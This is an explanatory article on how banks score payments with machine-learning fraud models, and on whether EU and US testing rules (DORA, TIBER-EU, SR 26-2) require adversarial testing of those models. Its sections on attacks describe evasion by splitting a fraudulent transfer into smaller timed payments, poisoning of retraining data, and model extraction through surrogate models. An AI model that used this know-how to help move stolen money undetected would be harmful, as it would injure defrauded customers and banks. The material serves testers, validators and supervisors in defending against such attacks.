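# Do bank penetration tests cover machine-learning models, and how would a fraud model be tested?

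## How a bank scores payments and how it tests its systems

Payment fraud detection means deciding whether each card payment or bank transfer is likely to be fraudulent. Millions of payments a day are too many for people to review, and machine learning is now widespread in the field, according to *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, a chapter of the Fraud Detection Handbook, an open textbook from the Université Libre de Bruxelles. The usual tool is a fraud model, a machine-learning model that scores each payment by how likely it is to be fraudulent.

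Penetration testing is a separate practice in which a bank authorises specialists to try to break into agreed systems, within agreed limits and time, and report how far they got. The fraud model runs on computers of the kind these specialists attack. Whether testing those computers also tests the model depends on how the bank turns a payment into a score and on what each kind of tester would report as a problem.

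### From payment to decision

Anna, an invented customer, has made 12 payments of about €60 each in the past 30 days, €720 in total. At 23:40 one evening, someone logged in as Anna orders a transfer of €1,900 to a payee she has never paid. The bank receives a short raw record of the order. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) uses two real datasets from a banking group. Their most relevant fields were the amount, the time, the customer, the payee's account number and its country, the internet address and network the order came from, and a session number.

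A €1,900 payment means little on its own, so the bank combines it with Anna's history to compute features, the numbers the model takes as input. Carminati and colleagues used counts, totals, averages and standard deviations over the past hour, day, week and month, some calculated separately for each payee or internet address. They added yes/no flags such as "first payment to this account" and represented the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 23:00 and midnight are close together. Anna's new payment raises her 30-day count from 12 to 13, her 30-day total from €720 to €2,620 and her average from €60 to about €202, and it switches on the new-payee flag.

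Some banks can also look up the payee's account. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud modelled on Brazil's Pix system, includes the account's age, the number of payments it has settled and any fraud markers against it. In the simulation, the number of payments settled over twelve months is almost enough by itself to separate fraud from genuine payments (an AUC of 0.986, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). Simulated data can be tidier than real data, so this result may indicate which features matter, but it is not a reliable measure of how well they would detect real fraud.

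The bank applies a procedure φ to the raw payment *r* and the customer's history *H* to compute the features *x* = φ(*r*, *H*). The model turns these features into a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, treats this score as the probability of fraud given the features. The bank picks a threshold *t* and blocks the payment, or sends it for review, when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*.

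Fixed rules work alongside the model and can still stop a payment that the model passes. In the system that *ARMS* describes, each rule accepts a payment, declines it or raises an alert, based on the score, a feature such as a risky amount, or both. Rules can contradict each other, so they have priorities, and staff can switch them on and off at any time. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a similar sequence for retail banking, in which the system scores the payment, applies business and fraud rules, and then alerts the customer. A fraud specialist steps in if the customer does not answer.

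Card systems run other checks before the model. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, the terminal first checks the PIN, balance and card status, and then simple blocking rules that ignore history are applied. Both steps take milliseconds and come before authorisation. The model runs just after authorisation, so in this design it cannot stop the payment it scores, only block the card before the next one. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes a real-time check, which has about a hundred milliseconds and usually uses only raw data, and a slower check that uses history. Newer systems seem to be getting better at using history in real time. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the live system at the payments company Ant International retrieves the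 customer's history and scores the payment within a limit of 120 milliseconds. A tester has to find out which design a bank uses before deciding what counts as a "missed" payment.

The threshold depends as much on staffing and customers' patience as on fraud. Ant International intervenes on only 0.5% of traffic because every intervention inconveniences legitimate users. If a bank stopped the same share of a million payments, of which 0.1% were fraudulent, it would stop 5,000 payments to catch at most 1,000 frauds. At least 4,000 of the stopped payments would be genuine, even if the model ranked every payment perfectly.

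Real models fall far short of that. On past data from three businesses, Han and colleagues' new model placed 28%, 10% and 14% of recorded fraud in the top-scoring 0.5%, while a more conventional model, built on the company's established risk indicators, placed between 4% and 7% there. Most recorded fraud fell below the cut-off even though no tester had disguised it. A count of how many disguised payments pass a test therefore means very little unless it is compared with the pass rate of ordinary fraud.

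Analysts handle the payments that raise an alert. They see the payment and its score in a case-management tool, call the customer and mark the payment genuine or fraudulent. They can check only a few alerts a day, and according to the Fraud Detection Handbook they may start ignoring alerts if too many are false.

### How the answer comes back

The analyst's verdict is a label, the recorded answer that the next version of the model learns from. Slower labels come from customers who spot a payment they never made and from chargebacks, which reverse disputed card payments. On the card system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the bank blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most followed within a week to ten days, though cardholders reported some frauds weeks later.

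Ant International waits even longer for fraud reports. Of the reports it had received for payments made in April and May 2026, about 66% had arrived within 30 days, 86% within 60 and 98% within 120. Those percentages exclude frauds not yet reported, so the true delay is, if anything, longer.

*ChequeMark* (2026), a study of cheque-deposit fraud on synthetic data, explains that some frauds stay unlabelled in the training data because labels can depend on manual reporting, late discovery and investigation after the fact. The labels are also a biased sample, because analysts mostly look at payments that the current system already flags as suspicious. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating card-fraud investigations, recommends random sampling to find new patterns that existing models miss.

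The bank then retrains the model on the labels it has. The comparison model in *SR-Fraud* (2026) has more than 100 features and is retrained every month, but only on payments whose labels have had two monthly cycles to mature. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system in which one classifier is trained on analysts' fresh verdicts and another on the slower labels, and their scores are combined using weights. Carminati and colleagues point out that many fraud systems retrain on payments they have classified as legitimate. If Anna's €1,900 transfer goes through and nobody complains in time, it can enter the next training set as an example of normal behaviour.

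Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait between decision and label the blind period. Banks try to cover it by watching for changes in the mix of incoming payments, written P(X). The chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent, written P(Y|X), matters more, but nobody can measure it without labels. Solozobov injected changes to both P(X) and P(Y|X) into a public set of about 590,000 transactions. The monitoring detected every change that altered the inputs but missed the one that affected only P(Y|X), which it could not have detected because it used only inputs. A careful fraudster aims for this kind of change by giving new frauds the same statistical profile as ordinary payments.

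### Four kinds of assurance work

Banks check their systems and models in several established ways, some of them required by law. The table gives the usual meaning of each term, though in practice the methods overlap and firms sell one under the name of another.

| Work | Who does it | What they look for | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | Security staff or a contractor, largely with automated scanners | Known weaknesses in systems and software | A known weakness on a named machine, such as a missing update |
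| Penetration test | Authorised testers, in-house or hired | A way into agreed systems, within agreed limits and time | A demonstrated break-in, with the steps to repeat it |
| Threat-led penetration test | A specialist team working covertly on live systems, guided by research into the bank's likely attackers | A route to the bank's most important services | A route that worked, and the points where defenders failed to notice or respond |
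| Model validation | People independent of the model's developers | Whether the model performs as intended for its purpose | Unsuitable data, an unsound assumption, or performance too weak for the purpose |

At Anna's bank, a scanner might flag an outdated software library on the server that hosts the fraud model. A penetration tester might get from a staff laptop to the scoring service and show that an intruder could raise the threshold. A threat-led team might spend months imitating a criminal group and reach the payment system without touching the model. A validator would use last year's labelled payments to check how many frauds the model caught and how many genuine customers it stopped.

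None of this has to include an adversarial test, in which someone deliberately tries to make a model give the wrong answer, for example by shaping a payment so that the fraud model lets it through. A bank could include such a test in a penetration test or a validation, but neither necessarily has one. When a report says that the fraud model was "in scope", it is worth asking whether the testers examined the systems that host the model, the data flow and interfaces around it, or the model's decisions.

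### Attacks on the model

The names for these attacks come from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for the field in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classes evasion as a violation of integrity and model extraction as a compromise of privacy. It lists poisoning under both integrity and availability, because bad training data can bias a model or make it useless.

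**Evasion** means shaping a fraudulent payment so that the model passes it. A thief with Anna's login sends several smaller transfers at hours when she usually pays, instead of one for €1,900 at night.

**Poisoning** means getting misleading examples into the data the bank uses to retrain the model. A gang might run frauds small enough that victims overlook them, until the bank has recorded a pattern of payments as genuine. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, doubt that this is easy, because a production system handles so many payments each day that even a large group would struggle to add enough to matter. But they also note that some retraining schemes give recent data disproportionate weight, which could reduce the number of payments a gang needs.

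**Model extraction** means learning enough from a model's answers to build a working copy of it. For example, someone with many cards could make many purchases, note which ones go through and train a model to predict the outcome. The copy is a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target on which an attacker or tester can prepare attacks without alerting the bank. Surrogates can also be built without querying the target, as Carminati and colleagues did when they trained some of their surrogates on older bank data.

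Testers also classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, as an insider might, while a black-box attacker knows nothing about how it works. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Carminati and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows how the bank computes its features, but not the training data, the learning algorithm or the trained parameters.

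The black-box attacker in their study doesn't know how the model works but still has a month of the victim's past payments, perhaps copied from the banking app by malware, and a set of transactions from another bank or an old leak. Two tests labelled "black-box" can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so a test plan should list what the attacker has.

### A valid payment with the wrong score

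Suppose a penetration tester finds that the bank's transfer form lets one customer spend from another customer's account because the program is missing a check. A developer adds the check, the tester tries again and fails, and the bank closes the finding.

Suppose the tester finds a fraudulent transfer that scores below the threshold, so that *s*(φ(*r*, *H*)) < *t*. The login is valid, the balance is sufficient, every field has the right format, and the software has done what its programmers wrote, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. The bank can lower *t*, which stops more genuine customers. It can also add a rule against that pattern, or retrain the model with the payment marked as fraud. Any of these changes may catch this transfer and still miss similar ones that differ by a few euros or a few hours.

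One fraud that passes proves very little, since every working fraud model lets some through. The bank needs to know what share of disguised frauds pass, how much more often they pass than undisguised ones, how much money they involve, and how many more genuine payments it would have to stop to reduce that share. A penetration-test report built around individual vulnerabilities and their repair is poorly suited to reporting these figures.

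Some weaknesses in a fraud model overlap with ordinary software flaws. A scoring service that shows exact scores to outsiders makes the model easier to extract, and a feature calculation can silently enter zero when the customer's history fails to load. The bank can fix both like any other software flaw, and an ordinary penetration test might well find them. Those fixes leave the model's statistical weaknesses in place. Vassilev and colleagues note that machine learning in general is open to attacks beyond those that traditional software faces, because it is based on data.

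### Why fraud data are not like images

Much of the early success in adversarial machine learning came from image recognition, where researchers change pixels slightly until a classifier gives the wrong answer. An attacker with the image file can change any pixel, and few rules connect one pixel with the next. Payment data are far more constrained. The fraud detectors that Carminati and colleagues studied use a few dozen features that depend on each other, many of them totals or averages over time.

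A standard image-style method, applied to Anna's case, might report that the model would pass a payment of €1,900 if her 30-day total were €900. That payment is impossible, because she has already spent €720 and a transfer of €1,900 would bring the total to €2,620. The method has found feature values that the model would pass, but the thief can only send payments. Carminati and colleagues warn that in many cases no real payment corresponds to the features such a method returns.

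In one analysis, the thief fully controls only the payment's amount and time. The payee is usually a money mule, a person whose account receives the stolen funds, and so is someone the victim has not paid before. Lunghi and colleagues also describe features that a fraudster cannot observe, such as the average number of recent frauds at a shop terminal. Each payment also changes the history the bank uses to score the next one, so a series of five small transfers can't be treated as five independent payments.

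Fraud also makes up only 0.1% to 1% of a typical bank dataset, according to Carminati and colleagues, so a model has few examples to learn from. One of the three Ant International businesses had just 732 positive cases in its training set. According to Lunghi and colleagues, this imbalance can also make most attack methods less effective unless the attacker adjusts for it.

Banks and fraudsters both get poor feedback. A researcher testing an image classifier can query it thousands of times and get immediate answers, whereas a fraudster needs a stolen card or login for each series of attempts, and a payment that goes through today may still lead an analyst to block the card tomorrow. These obstacles give banks some protection, but Lunghi and colleagues caution that they also make the threat hard to estimate, and a bank that overestimates it will raise more false alarms and miss more ordinary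 fraud. A realistic test has to start with a sequence of raw payments that a thief could send and run them through the bank's own feature calculations before the model scores them.

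## What penetration-testing rules and standards put in scope

A bank can test its fraud model at three levels. The first is the hosting systems, which are the servers, cloud accounts, software libraries and administrator logins that keep the model running. The second is the data flow and interfaces that carry information into the model and answers out of it, including the feature calculations, stored customer histories, threshold setting and analysts' labels. The third is the model's decisions, or scores, where a tester checks whether a thief can send a valid payment through the normal channel and have the model pass it.

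At Anna's bank, a tester would reach the hosting systems by taking over an administrator's account on the scoring server. A tester on the internal network would reach the data flow by changing the new-payee flag from 1 to 0 before the model reads it. A tester would reach the decisions, without tampering with the bank's software, by logging in as Anna and sending €380 a day for five days instead of €1,900 at once.

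A penetration-testing rule can require a test at one of these levels or only allow it. The rule requires the test if a bank that skipped it would not comply.

### Yearly and three-yearly tests under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a 2022 regulation on how financial firms prepare for cyberattacks and computer failures. In the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, Article 24 requires all but the smallest firms to run appropriate tests at least once a year on all information and communication technology (ICT) systems and applications that support critical or important functions. The testers can be employees or contractors, as long as they are independent.

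Article 25 gives examples of suitable tests, including vulnerability scans, network security assessments, source code reviews, scenario-based tests, performance tests, end-to-end tests and penetration tests. The list follows the words "such as", so a bank can add other kinds of test, possibly including an adversarial test of a fraud model.

How far the duty extends depends on which functions count as critical or important. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook for threat-led tests, reproduces DORA's definition. A function qualifies if its disruption would materially harm the firm's finances or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence or with financial services law. Customer payments at a retail bank would almost certainly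 qualify, and the scoring service is an application that supports them.

Article 26 also requires firms that the authorities select to run a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though a supervisor can ask for a longer or shorter interval. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions and take place on live production systems. The firm identifies the systems, processes and technologies that support those functions, including any it has outsourced, and the authorities validate the scope. Article 27 sets requirements for the testers.

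Articles 24 to 26 don't mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or models. This doesn't exempt a fraud model, just as it doesn't exempt databases or mobile apps, which also go unmentioned. The yearly testing duty applies to the scoring service like any other application, but the articles don't specify what a tester should try against it. A bank that scans the service's servers and attacks its interfaces can reasonably claim to have run "appropriate" tests. A supervisor who wanted more would have to rely on that word and on Article 24's instruction to consider the "evolving landscape of ICT risk".

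If a supplier runs the fraud model, the bank remains fully responsible for compliance and has to ensure that the supplier takes part in any threat-led test that includes the model. If such a test could harm the supplier's customers outside DORA's scope, several banks can agree to a pooled test of the supplier's services. That could suit a fraud model that many banks rent, but the articles again don't specify what the testers should try to achieve.

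### What goes into the scope document

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure for threat-led tests. It took effect on 8 July 2025, according to the National Law Review. It applies by default to systemically important banks and to payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt a firm whose impact or risk profile does not justify a test.

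The bank has to submit a scope document, approved by its management body, within six months of the authority's notification. In it, the bank lists all its critical or important functions and, for each one in scope, the ICT systems that support it. For each system, the bank states whether a supplier runs it and which countries' operations use it. It also outlines the system's "flags", which are the objectives the testers try to reach there, and states whether each flag concerns confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability.

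Anna's bank could enter customer payments as the function, the fraud-scoring service as one of the systems, and "change the blocking threshold without approval" as the flag, under integrity. The entry would be complete, but it would lead a tester to probe the hosting systems and the data flow, not to disguise a fraudulent payment.

The bank must explain why it left a function out of scope, but it doesn't have to explain which attacks it left untried on a system that is in scope. This seems to be how a test can skip the model's decisions without the bank having to account for it. The attestation that the authority issues at the end must include the dates, the functions in scope, the suppliers that took part and whether the bank used its own testers. It could therefore show that the payments function went through a threat-led test without showing whether anyone tried to fool the fraud model.

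The regulation does not mention AI, machine learning or fraud. In it, the Commission describes ordinary penetration tests as useful for finding technical and configuration vulnerabilities, "often of a single system or environment in isolation". By that description, an ordinary test covers the hosting systems and the technical side of the interfaces. Threat-led tests are broader because they follow an attack across the whole bank, including its staff and procedures.

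### TIBER-EU

Banks and authorities can use TIBER-EU as a manual for these tests. The ECB (2025) notes in a guide for the banks it supervises that TIBER-EU is not binding, unlike DORA and the Commission's regulation.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) describes a method that starts with critical or important functions and works down to every possible flag. The handbook suggests at most ten functions per firm as a rule of thumb and requires at least one flag for each system in scope. Its examples of a flag are compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the target system.

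An older template, the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2020), sorts flags by threats to "the information held on each system or service". That fits a stolen customer list or an altered account balance, but it fits a disguised payment less well because every record of the payment can be accurate and only the model's judgement wrong. The newest national form, the Dutch central bank's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Format* (2026), has much the same structure, with sections for functions, the systems and services that support them, and flags.

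In the handbook's example of an attack, the testers research the bank and prepare tools, break in through servers, applications or staff, and then move to more valuable systems until they reach the flags. Each step gives them more access. A thief who already has Anna's login can go straight to the payment form and would gain little from more access to the bank's network.

The chapters on preparing, planning and running a test don't mention AI or machine learning. But one of the three or more scenarios in a test may be a "scenario-X", which can use techniques that experts expect but nobody has yet seen. The Commission's regulation also allows one such scenario. An attack on a fraud model's decisions would fit this description.

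### Test standards outside EU law

Three other documents influence which tests banks buy. CBEST, the Bank of England's framework for threat-led testing, starts from the most important services and works down to the systems that support them, as TIBER-EU does. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, requires yearly penetration tests of the environment in which a firm stores, processes or transmits card data, and further tests after significant changes. NIST SP 800-115, a 2008 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains general methods for testing the security of systems and networks.

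All three documents mainly cover systems, networks and applications, so they most likely lead testers to the systems that host a model and many of its interfaces. A card-fraud model could fall within a PCI DSS test because it handles card data, and the tester would then look for ways to steal that data. A bank that relies on one of these documents should still check the current edition for any requirements on models.

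The EU texts compare as follows.

| Document | How it defines the scope | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, Articles 24 and 25 | Yearly tests of all ICT systems and applications behind critical or important functions | Requires tests of the hosting systems and interfaces; allows tests of decisions |
| DORA, Article 26 | Several or all critical or important functions, on live systems, at least every three years | Can reach all three levels, but requires no test of decisions |
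| Regulation 2025/1190 | Functions, the ICT systems behind them, and flags in those systems | Hosting systems and data flow, depending on the flags; decisions only if a flag or scenario includes them |
| TIBER-EU (non-binding) | Functions and the people, processes and technologies behind them, with at least one flag per system | As for Regulation 2025/1190, with scenario-X as the likeliest place for decisions |

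### Why tests tend to stop before the decisions

The best-documented reason is the form of the scope document, which has a place for functions, systems and flags but no prompt to list the judgements a system makes. Another reason is how scenarios are chosen. An outside intelligence provider studies who is likely to attack the bank and how, and the ECB asks for scenarios based on "what is realistic rather than theoretically possible". At most one scenario, called scenario-X, may depart from the provider's evidence. If the provider finds no recorded case of criminals deliberately evading a fraud model, the test can include such an attack only as scenario-X, in place of any other speculative threat.

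The Commission asks for an external team whose manager has at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red-team testing, which means imitating real attackers. At least two more testers need two years each. The listed skills include reconnaissance, exploit development, social engineering, physical break-ins and knowledge of the bank's business, but not statistics or machine learning. A bank can ask for those anyway, and some testers surely have them, so a general shortage of modelling skills among testers remains an inference. Still, a fully compliant team may have nobody who can build a surrogate model.

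The Commission bars testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, modifying information in an uncontrolled way and deliberately compromising the continuity of critical functions. The ECB's list of acts that contracts should forbid also includes blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. Neither list mentions fraudulent payments, so a small transfer between accounts that the bank controls, approved in advance by the few insiders who manage the test, would seem to comply. But each test plan must list the tactics that testers may and may not use, and a cautious bank could easily rule out moving money. How often banks do so can only be inferred.

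Live payments carry a risk that the bank has to manage, and the Commission requires it to consider corrupted data and incomplete restoration of systems. Test payments change the histories the bank uses to compute features, and they can later enter the training data with the wrong label. The required clean-up includes passwords, backdoors, malware and backups but does not list training data, so the bank would have to address that separately.

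For threat-led tests, lack of time is not a strong explanation. Their active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, which should be enough to send a series of disguised payments and see which ones pass. Testers also know which of their payments are fraudulent, so they don't have to wait for customers' reports. Poisoning is harder to fit in. On the retraining schedule of the *SR-Fraud* comparison model, a payment from the first day of the test would reach the training data after about two months, leaving at best three weeks to observe the effect. Ordinary penetration tests are often much shorter, so lack of time is a plausible explanation for them, though this is an inference.

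Another inferred reason is that testers and their tools look for known flaws. A €380 transfer that one bank's model misclassifies could not appear on any list of published weaknesses. The NIST vocabulary by Vassilev and colleagues defines this type of attack, evasion, but the definition doesn't give a scanner anything specific to look for.

The way banks close findings may also discourage testers from reporting wrong scores. DORA requires firms to check that they have "fully addressed" every weakness they find, but hardly any change to a fraud model can meet that standard, because some frauds will always get through. A tester who reports one misjudged payment therefore gives the bank a finding that it may never be able to close. The bank could avoid this by agreeing on an acceptable rate of missed fraud and treating only a higher rate as a weakness.

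Ownership of the model probably matters too, though this is again an inference from how banks divide work. The security department orders the penetration test, and a fraud or data-science team looks after the model. Each may assume the other has checked the model, particularly if model-risk rules, such as the US guidance, already require validation. Threat-led tests can make this problem worse because only a small group may know about them. The ECB suggests that this group include experts from the relevant business areas, so a bank could bring in a fraud modeller without telling the rest of the modeller's team.

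### The argument that the rules already cover the model

These texts can also be read the opposite way, as technology-neutral and already covering the model's decisions. DORA requires yearly testing of all applications that support critical or important functions, with no exception for software that learns from data. The definition of those functions includes defective performance. A fraud model can run without interruption and still perform defectively by letting too many frauds through. If that put the bank in breach of a legal duty to monitor payments, the definition would seem to apply.

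Evasion also fits the security terms, because Vassilev and colleagues class it as a violation of integrity, which is one of the aspects a flag can cover. The Commission requires at least one scenario to involve compromised data integrity. Testers must also report "vulnerabilities and other findings", so a wrong score would belong in the report even if nobody considers it a vulnerability.

Threat-led testers imitate criminals, many of whom want money, so a team could choose "move money undetected" as its goal. *Inside the Scope Specification Document*, an unsigned guide on doratlpt.pages.dev, gives "the ability to authorise a transaction" as an example of a flag. The guide is weak evidence of what banks do, but it shows that at least one writer on these tests sees payments as a natural target.

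When testers get stuck in a TIBER-EU test, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network. The ECB advises against switching off security controls as a leg-up. A fraud model is a security control in the ordinary sense, so a team that tried to move money through the live system should normally have to get past it.

These points show that the present rules allow a bank to test its model's decisions and that a supervisor could reasonably suggest doing so, but they don't show that a bank must. The ECB cautions that a function can be in scope without the testers ever targeting it, because what they attack depends on the scenarios and the route they take.

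A test whose goal is to move money also lets the testers choose their route. Testers who control a payment operator's workstation might insert a transfer after the scoring step, add the payee to a list of trusted accounts or raise the blocking threshold. These would be serious findings about the hosting systems or the data flow, but they would not show how the model scores a disguised payment. A sensible team will usually take the easiest route, which may well avoid the model if the team gets administrator access.

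In these tests, "undetected" means that the blue team, the people who protect the bank's networks and information systems, didn't notice the attack. The Commission's examples of the blue team's work are the security operations centre, infrastructure services, the helpdesk and incident management. Fraud analysts aren't among the examples, although a bank could include them in the team. If it doesn't, testers might accurately report that the blue team noticed nothing even though a fraud analyst had called the customer about the payment.

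The argument from integrity depends on what "integrity" means. For Vassilev and colleagues, a model has lost integrity if it gives the wrong answer because someone manipulated its input. The Commission's required scenario concerns the integrity of *data*, which can stay correct throughout an evasion attack. For example, Anna's account really did send €380 to that payee at that time. Poisoning fits the requirement better because it leaves wrong labels in the bank's records.

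Even a team that attacks the model directly would learn little from reaching its flag. The test report has to list the flags that testers reached and those they missed. That is a sensible way to record whether someone got into a server, but a fraud can get past a fraud model by luck. In the best of Han and colleagues' results, ordinary frauds pass 72% of the time. At that rate, three ordinary frauds in a row would all pass about 37% of the time if their chances are independent (0.72³ ≈ 0.37). Three successful transfers in a threat-led test would therefore be poor evidence that the testers' disguise had worked.

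### What supervisors asked of banks in 2026

European supervisors paid much more attention to AI and cyber risk in 2026. On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent the chief executives of the euro area's significant banks a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). She warned that new AI models can find software vulnerabilities and produce working attacks at unprecedented speed, which leaves banks less time to repair a flaw before someone exploits it. She described this as a lasting change that makes existing risks faster and larger without creating entirely new ones.

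She asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October 2026. In the short term, the plans should speed up software repairs, improve monitoring and detection, and check that the bank manages its suppliers properly. Systems that attackers can reach from the internet come first. For the longer term, she asked banks to replace outdated technology, strengthen internal barriers and improve recovery arrangements. ECB staff will discuss the plans with individual banks, compare them across the sector and share the conclusions.

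The letter is about attackers who use AI against banks' computer systems and doesn't mention attacks on the banks' own fraud models. The closest passage is a request that banks review their risk limits in light of "the internal use of such models" and their indirect exposure to them. "Such models" most naturally means the powerful new AI systems discussed in the rest of the letter. A bank could read the phrase as including its fraud model, but the letter gives it no particular reason to.

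The testing advice has the same focus. Buch suggested exercises on fast, high-volume attacks, ransomware, supplier or cloud failures, and "zero-day" flaws, which have no fix yet. She also asked banks to assess the risks of AI-based security tools before using them and to keep people in charge of them. None of the suggested exercises involves disguised payments.

A bank that follows this advice will probably protect its fraud model's servers and interfaces better, making it harder for an intruder to copy the model or change its threshold. The model would still score a thief using Anna's login the same way, though the improved monitoring might catch the stolen login first.

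The letter could slightly delay work on models. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It will also consider relief from other supervisory work case by case, including the follow-up of earlier recommendations outside the letter's main areas. If a supervisor had already recommended better testing of a fraud model, the bank might now get more time to do it. This is only a possibility, because Buch also told banks to deal with open ICT security findings without delay.

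Other authorities took a similar position. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a warning the same day about systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models and welcomed the ECB's letter. The letter's references include a May 2026 joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience by the Bank of England, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury.

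The three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and securities markets at EU level, supported the ESRB's warning. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), they are working with national authorities to clarify what they expect of financial firms under existing rules. They could use that work to state whether "appropriate tests" under DORA should include attempts to fool a bank's own models.

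## What model-risk rules and AI guidance ask for

If a penetration test doesn't cover the fraud model's decisions, a bank can reply that model validation already checks them. The gap hardly matters if the validators try to get disguised frauds past the model. Otherwise, the penetration testers and the validators may both have examined the model without trying to fool it.

### The US guidance of April 2026

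On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervise US banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7, the agencies' main guidance on the subject since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

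The agencies define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A fraud model fits this definition because it estimates the probability of fraud from a payment's features. The agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They confirm that its principles apply to other AI models, so the usual fraud model is in scope. If Anna's bank added a generative model to read the messages that customers attach to transfers, the guidance would not cover that model.

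The definition also leaves out fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. Anna's bank might, for example, stop any transfer above €5,000 to a new payee. A validator who followed the definition closely would examine the model's scores but not this rule, although a thief has to get past both.

The agencies describe several ways to test a model. In an out-of-sample test, the bank scores payments that the developers held back from training. In an out-of-time test, the payments come from a different period, usually a later one. Back-testing compares the model's past output with what happened, for example by counting how many payments later reported as fraud had scored above the threshold. The agencies also mention comparing the model with others, critically examining data quality and analyzing outliers.

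Anna's bank could train a model on payments from January to June, test it on payments from July to September, and then check every month whether it still catches the expected share of fraud. The monthly check is ongoing monitoring, which the agencies recommend because products, clients, data and market conditions change. Their list of changes doesn't include criminals adapting to the model, and the guidance doesn't mention deliberate attacks, adversaries or fraud.

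A validator who wanted to run an adversarial test could still cite what the agencies call "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Trying to evade a fraud model would be a reasonable way to begin challenging it. The agencies also tie validation to a model's purpose, and a fraud model is meant to stop people who try to evade it. But the validator has to make this argument, because someone who runs only the tests named in the guidance follows it just as well.

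Even the named tests are optional. The agencies write that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Skipping an adversarial test, or even a back-test, would therefore not in itself draw criticism. In a footnote, the agencies add that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank could therefore face action if it lost large sums because it ignored a known weakness in its fraud model.

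Many banks buy their fraud models, which makes validation harder. The agencies consider it important to validate a supplier's model but accept that the supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. They suggest that the bank monitor the model and compare its output with real outcomes, which is again a back-test. A tester can also run an adversarial test without the supplier's code by sending payments through the service and recording its outputs, if the contract allows it.

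The US position may change. The OCC announced in its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Banks can look for test methods in the US Treasury's February 2026 AI framework and in NIST's 2026 draft on testing AI. Both are voluntary, so neither can require an adversarial test.

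### Why a good back-test can mislead

Suppose Anna's bank validates a new fraud model on 1,000 frauds from last year. In 900 of them, the thief sent one large transfer. In the other 100, the thief split the money into smaller transfers over several days. The model catches 90% of the single transfers and 20% of the split ones, so it catches 830 frauds, or 83%. The bank had asked for at least 80%, so the validator approves the model.

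The bank starts using it, and thieves notice that large transfers now fail. There are again 1,000 frauds the next year, but 700 of them are split.

| Kind of fraud | Share the model catches | Frauds last year | Caught last year | Frauds next year | Caught next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large transfer | 90% | 900 | 810 | 300 | 270 |
| Several small transfers | 20% | 100 | 20 | 700 | 140 |
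| Total | | 1,000 | 830 | 1,000 | 410 |

The validator made no mistake, and the model is as good at catching each kind of fraud as it was before. But the share of all fraud it catches has fallen from 83% to 41% because the thieves changed the mix of frauds they attempt.

In general, if a share *w*ₖ of frauds uses method *k* and the model catches a share *r*ₖ of those, the overall detection rate is *R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ. A back-test measures *R* using past values of *w*ₖ. Thieves control these weights and can shift them towards the method with the lowest *r*ₖ. In this example, they could push the detection rate down to 20% without inventing a new method.

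They have good reason to do so. A single transfer of €1,900 gets through 10% of the time, which gives the thief €190 on average. If the thief splits the €1,900 into five smaller transfers, and the model either passes or stops all five together, the money gets through 80% of the time and the thief gets €1,520 on average.

An out-of-time test doesn't solve this problem. According to the Federal Reserve, validation generally happens before a model is first used. At that point, no thief has seen the new model's decisions, so even the most recent frauds in the data are responses to the system it will replace.

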